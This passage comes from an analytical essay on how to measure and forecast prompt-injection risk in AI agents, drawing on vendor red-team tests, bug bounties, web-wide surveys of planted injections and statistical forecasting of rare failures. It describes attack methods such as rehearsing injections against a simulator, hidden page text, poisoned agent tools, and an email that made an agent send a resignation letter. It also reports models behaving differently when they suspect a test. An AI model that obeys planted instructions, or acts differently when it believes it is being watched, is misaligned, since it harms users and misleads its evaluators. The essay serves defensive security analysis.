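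| 1,000 exposures, all in one random scenario | about 10 hijacks | 98% chance of none, 2% chance of about 500 |
| 100 tries at each target | 63% of targets breached | 2% of targets breached |
| Next try at a target already breached once | 1% chance of success | 50% chance of success |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds when each has a 1% chance. In the concentrated system, 100 attempts breach nearly every weak target and none of the others, so further attempts would not raise the share of targets breached above 2%.

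The second row is often more realistic for a poisoned public page, because agents that read the same page tend to be doing similar things. The expected number of hijacks is 10 in both systems. But in the concentrated system, most poisoned pages hijack no agents and a few hijack half the agents that read them, so a developer could go a long time without an incident and then have a very large one.

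The concentrated system is also easier for an operator to check. If the operator's workflow is one of the weak ones, ten test attempts have a 99.9% chance of revealing it. In the uniform system, the operator would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

### Are the tests too generous to the attacker?

Anthropic calls the threat model behind its coding, computer-use and browser tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and because repeated attempts make detection more likely.

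Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out. In the uniform system, the share of targets breached within 100 tries drops from 63% to 17%. In the concentrated system it drops only from 2% to 1.9%, because an attacker who has found a weak target usually succeeds within a try or two. The chance of detection is therefore a good reason to discount a high per-scenario rate mainly when that rate comes from rare, scattered successes rather than a few very weak scenarios. The 5% is only an illustration, since Anthropic doesn't say how often failed injections alert anyone in practice.

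The main objection is that attackers can rehearse. Anyone can subscribe to a popular browser agent or install a coding agent, then practise on it without alerting the eventual victim. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, built by OpenAI, that works this way. The attacker proposes an injection, sends it to a simulator of the target agent, reads a full record of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the text, repeating this several times before settling on a final version.

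OpenAI's attacker also had access to the agent's reasoning traces, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI hopes that this access, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power will let it find attacks first. Although outsiders can rehearse too, they learn less from each failure, so the Atlas work shows only that rehearsal is effective for an insider.

How much rehearsal helps an attacker depends on why attempts fail. In the uniform system, suppose the attacker practises with 100 different injections before planting one on a page that 1,000 agents will read. If every injection works 1% of the time by luck, practice doesn't help, and whichever one the attacker plants will hijack about ten agents. But if one injection in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a good one and can then hijack all 1,000. Both cases have a per-attempt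 rate of 1% and a per-scenario rate of 63% at 100 attempts, so the published rates can't distinguish them, but rerunning the successful injections would. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that had worked on Claude models worked again at least half the time, which suggests that rehearsal would help attackers.

There is some evidence that attackers outside the laboratory also prepare patiently. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found one injection spread widely across the web that appeared to be a test, possibly meant to identify vulnerable AI systems before a more damaging attack. In another case, the publisher of a tool for AI agents released 15 clean versions before adding a line that sent users' data out. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic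 AI security failures in production* (2026) describes this as the first malicious server found in the wild for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. That attack relied on hidden code instead of an injection.

Anthropic raises the other objection in its own cards, noting that one injection in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. An attacker can then make thousands of attempts without targeting anyone more than once. No single victim sees a suspicious series of failures, although a developer that monitors all its customers might notice the same text appearing repeatedly.

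Even so, an attacker who rehearses on a copy of the product still doesn't know the victim's task, private files or company instructions, whereas Gray Swan trained Shade, an attacker used in Anthropic's tests, on the exact scenarios it later attacked. Anthropic's case is therefore strongest for an agent that a company has built for itself and that outsiders can't access. For a mass-market product with default settings and common tasks, a per-scenario rate at 200 attempts seems a reasonable estimate of how often a determined attacker could find an injection that works. The number of people harmed would then depend on how many the injection reached and how reliably it worked when reused.

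The target may also behave differently in a test than in deployment. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an imitation web of thousands of simulated sites that the company built to test Chrome's browsing agent. Google's engineers found that an obviously artificial address or a half-finished site could make the model suspect a test and behave differently. They therefore let the agent visit realistic addresses and secretly redirect its traffic to the imitation.

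A model that suspects it is being tested might be unusually careful, which would make the measured rates too low, or it might treat the harm as unreal and comply, which would make them too high. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 very consistently rated records of its real internal use as more realistic than most test records. When researchers altered the model's internal state to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately. These tests covered the model's general conduct, so the effect on injection rates could be different.

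### A bug bounty and a browser agent

The one-week bug bounty in the Opus 4.8 card comes closer to real conditions than a fixed attack set, because people attacked the new model directly. Gray Swan ran it for Anthropic with 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and the browser. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes without knowing which model they were attacking. Each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model.

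Anthropic reports a per-attempt rate, the share of submitted chat attempts that succeeded. On this measure, Opus 4.8 came between Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other developers. The limit of one success per person and scenario probably lowers the rate, since participants had no reason to repeat an attack that worked. Anthropic didn't give a per-scenario rate. With 12 scenarios, that rate could only have moved in steps of 8.3 percentage points, and a week of expert effort might have broken most scenarios for every model.

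For the bounty, Anthropic switched off the protections its customers normally have, and it calls the results a lower bound on how robust the deployed systems are. Models from other developers ran in their production configuration, which may have included safeguards. In July, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5.

OpenAI's account of Atlas covers a deployed product but includes neither rate. OpenAI writes that its automated attacker found a new class of attacks, and that it responded by training a new version of the browser agent and releasing it to all Atlas users. In one demonstration, when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. Some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming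 or in outside reports.

Those results show that serious attacks on the earlier version were possible. Readers would need the number of attempts and scenarios to estimate how likely those attacks were, and the same numbers for the new version to judge the update. OpenAI says it continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker, so any published rate would also need a date and a model version.

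### Injections in the wild

Several groups have searched the public web for injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) describes the most detailed search. The team scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 typical phrases, added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

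Most of these were crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common, with 3,504 copies, was only an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 were attempts by site owners to protect their data, 3,000 were meant to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

The crawl contained 9,676 affected pages, or about eight per million, which gives a rough idea of exposure. Results from the device search engines can't be used to estimate exposure, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched a suspicious phrase. To estimate how often such injections work, Khodayari and Acharya's team ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and four ways of presenting a page to the model. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, but was only 0.2% to 1.1%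 when the page kept its structure.

This is a per-attempt rate for real injections, measured in the laboratory. Combined with the crawl, it gives a rough estimate of the hijack rate for agents that read pages at random. A million page reads would include about eight affected pages, which at a 1% success rate would produce 0.08 hijacks, or one in roughly 12 million reads. Most of those hijacks would be harmless.

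But agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker will put an injection where suitable agents are likely to find it. The estimate also leaves out email, private documents and everything else a web crawl can't reach. And the researchers searched for typical phrases, so they would have missed an attack carefully refined to avoid them. The known injections are crude, which gives some support to Anthropic's view of real attackers, but that crudeness is partly a result of how the researchers searched.

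Google's threat intelligence team reached similar conclusions from crawls of two to three billion pages a month. *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), from the Japanese technology news site @IT, reports that only a very small number of injections tried to steal data. Many of those looked like experiments by individual site owners, and the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025 did not appear in significant numbers. The scan excluded most social media. Forcepoint did find attempts at financial fraud, including one aimed at agents that can make payments, with complete details for a PayPal transaction.

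Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use agents themselves to reduce their costs.

These surveys show how common planted injections are, but not how many agents read or obeyed them. The laboratory trials add a per-attempt rate for simple injections. Neither provides a per-scenario rate, because nobody observed an attacker trying repeatedly against the same target. Developers are in the best position to collect the missing data. A company that already scans what its agents read could publish the number of likely injections per million tool results and, after investigating a sample, the share that its agents followed.

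### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A popular agent may read far more pages in a day than any test contains. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 hijacks in a million exposures. To narrow the estimate without running many more tests, a developer needs more information from each attempt than whether it succeeded.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query makes the model produce a certain harmful output. A query that fails every time in a small test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. In most of their experiments, they calculated this chance for a specific harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigned to the sentence's words, which is much faster than sampling a million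 answers.

The method then uses the most dangerous queries in the test to predict the most dangerous ones in a larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a small number of standard shapes for how such extremes behave. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed version of the probabilities. This leads to a power law:

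−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

They estimate C and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. For example, suppose the top query in a hundred has a 10^(−6) chance of eliciting a harmful output and the top query in a thousand has a 10^(−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the power law predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The top query in 10,000 should have a chance of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the top query in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful outputs, yet a deployment 100 times as large is forecast to include a query that succeeds about once in 60 tries.

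Jones and colleagues use this curve to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer. The last of these is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_i) over all the queries, where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. It can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful output.

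The researchers tested the method by asking Claude models from 2024 for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared it with results for up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful output. The table gives the average errors as factors, so 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of only the highest ones.

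| Forecast | Typical error, Jones and colleagues' method | Typical error, comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| At least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 320 times |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the typical error in the table covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative. A smaller test scored complete answers to 10,000 queries by whether they contained a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

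This is accurate enough to tell whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion, but not to compare two models with similar rates. It also depends on two assumptions Jones and colleagues make, that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test and that the people writing them don't adapt to the model. Prompt injection often violates these assumptions. For example, the attacks from Gray Swan's longer-trained coding attacker weren't a larger sample of the earlier ones, so extrapolating from the July test couldn't be expected to predict their success against Opus 5.

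Published agent tests are also too coarse for the method. The lowest nonzero rate they can measure for a scenario is 10% with ten attempts and 0.5% with 200, but the forecasts rely on differences between much smaller probabilities. A hijack is a series of actions instead of one fixed sentence, so testers can't read its probability from the model and would have to run the agent many times. Jones and colleagues didn't test agents under injection, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests.

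They suggest using the same method to monitor a deployed system. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and estimate how much longer the system can run before a failure becomes likely. Because the data would come from actual use, unrepresentative tests would be less of a problem. The developer could also update the forecast as attackers changed their methods.

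### What both rates leave out

Both rates give equal weight to any hijack that achieves its scenario's goal, whether it adds a silly sentence to a summary or empties a bank account. The harm an attacker can do depends largely on what the agent can access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data after a single successful injection. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions.

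Such limits can greatly reduce losses without changing either rate. If 1,000 exposures lead to ten hijacks and an attacker can steal $20,000 in each, the expected loss is $200,000. With a $50 spending limit per hijack, it is at most $500. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when it doesn't need an account, and to give it narrow tasks instead of asking it to do whatever their emails require.

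The rates also give every scenario equal weight, regardless of how common it is in real use. In the concentrated system, 2% of scenarios are weak. If those scenarios make up 20% of real use, the true per-attempt rate is 10%, and if they make up 0.1%, it is 0.05%. An operator can correct for this by multiplying each scenario's rate by its share of real exposures and adding the results, but only if the developer publishes results for each scenario.

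The mix of surfaces matters in the same way. For Opus 4.8 with thinking on and no safeguards, the per-attempt rate was 7.03% in coding and 31.5% in the browser. The weighted rate is about 9.5% for a company whose exposures are 90% coding and 10% browsing, and about 29% for one with the opposite mix. This comparison is rough because different attackers produced the two rates. One analysis cited by Help Net Security found that coding was the main business use of AI by nearly a factor of ten.

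A test normally ends when the attack succeeds or fails, so it doesn't measure how quickly someone would notice the hijack or whether they could undo the damage. A company can restore deleted files from a backup but can't retrieve a leaked customer list. Faster removal also limits the number of exposures. In March 2026, an attacker placed a malicious version of LiteLLM, a software package that connects many agent systems to language models, in a public repository. It stayed there for about three hours, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. If downloads came at a constant pace, removing it after 20 minutes would have cut them to about 5,200. This attack also came through code, but a poisoned web page would likewise keep spreading harm while it stayed online.

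Finally, a test can include only the scenarios its designers thought of. Google notes that a browser agent can encounter an injection in an image, in a label meant for screen readers, or in a tool that a website offers to agents, and at any step of a long task. Agents also take instructions from the add-ons users install. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious and in 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. These are shares of suspicious components, so they don't show how common poisoned tools are overall or how often agents obey them. A test with no poisoned tools would give the same two rates for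 an agent that ignores their instructions and for one that always follows them.
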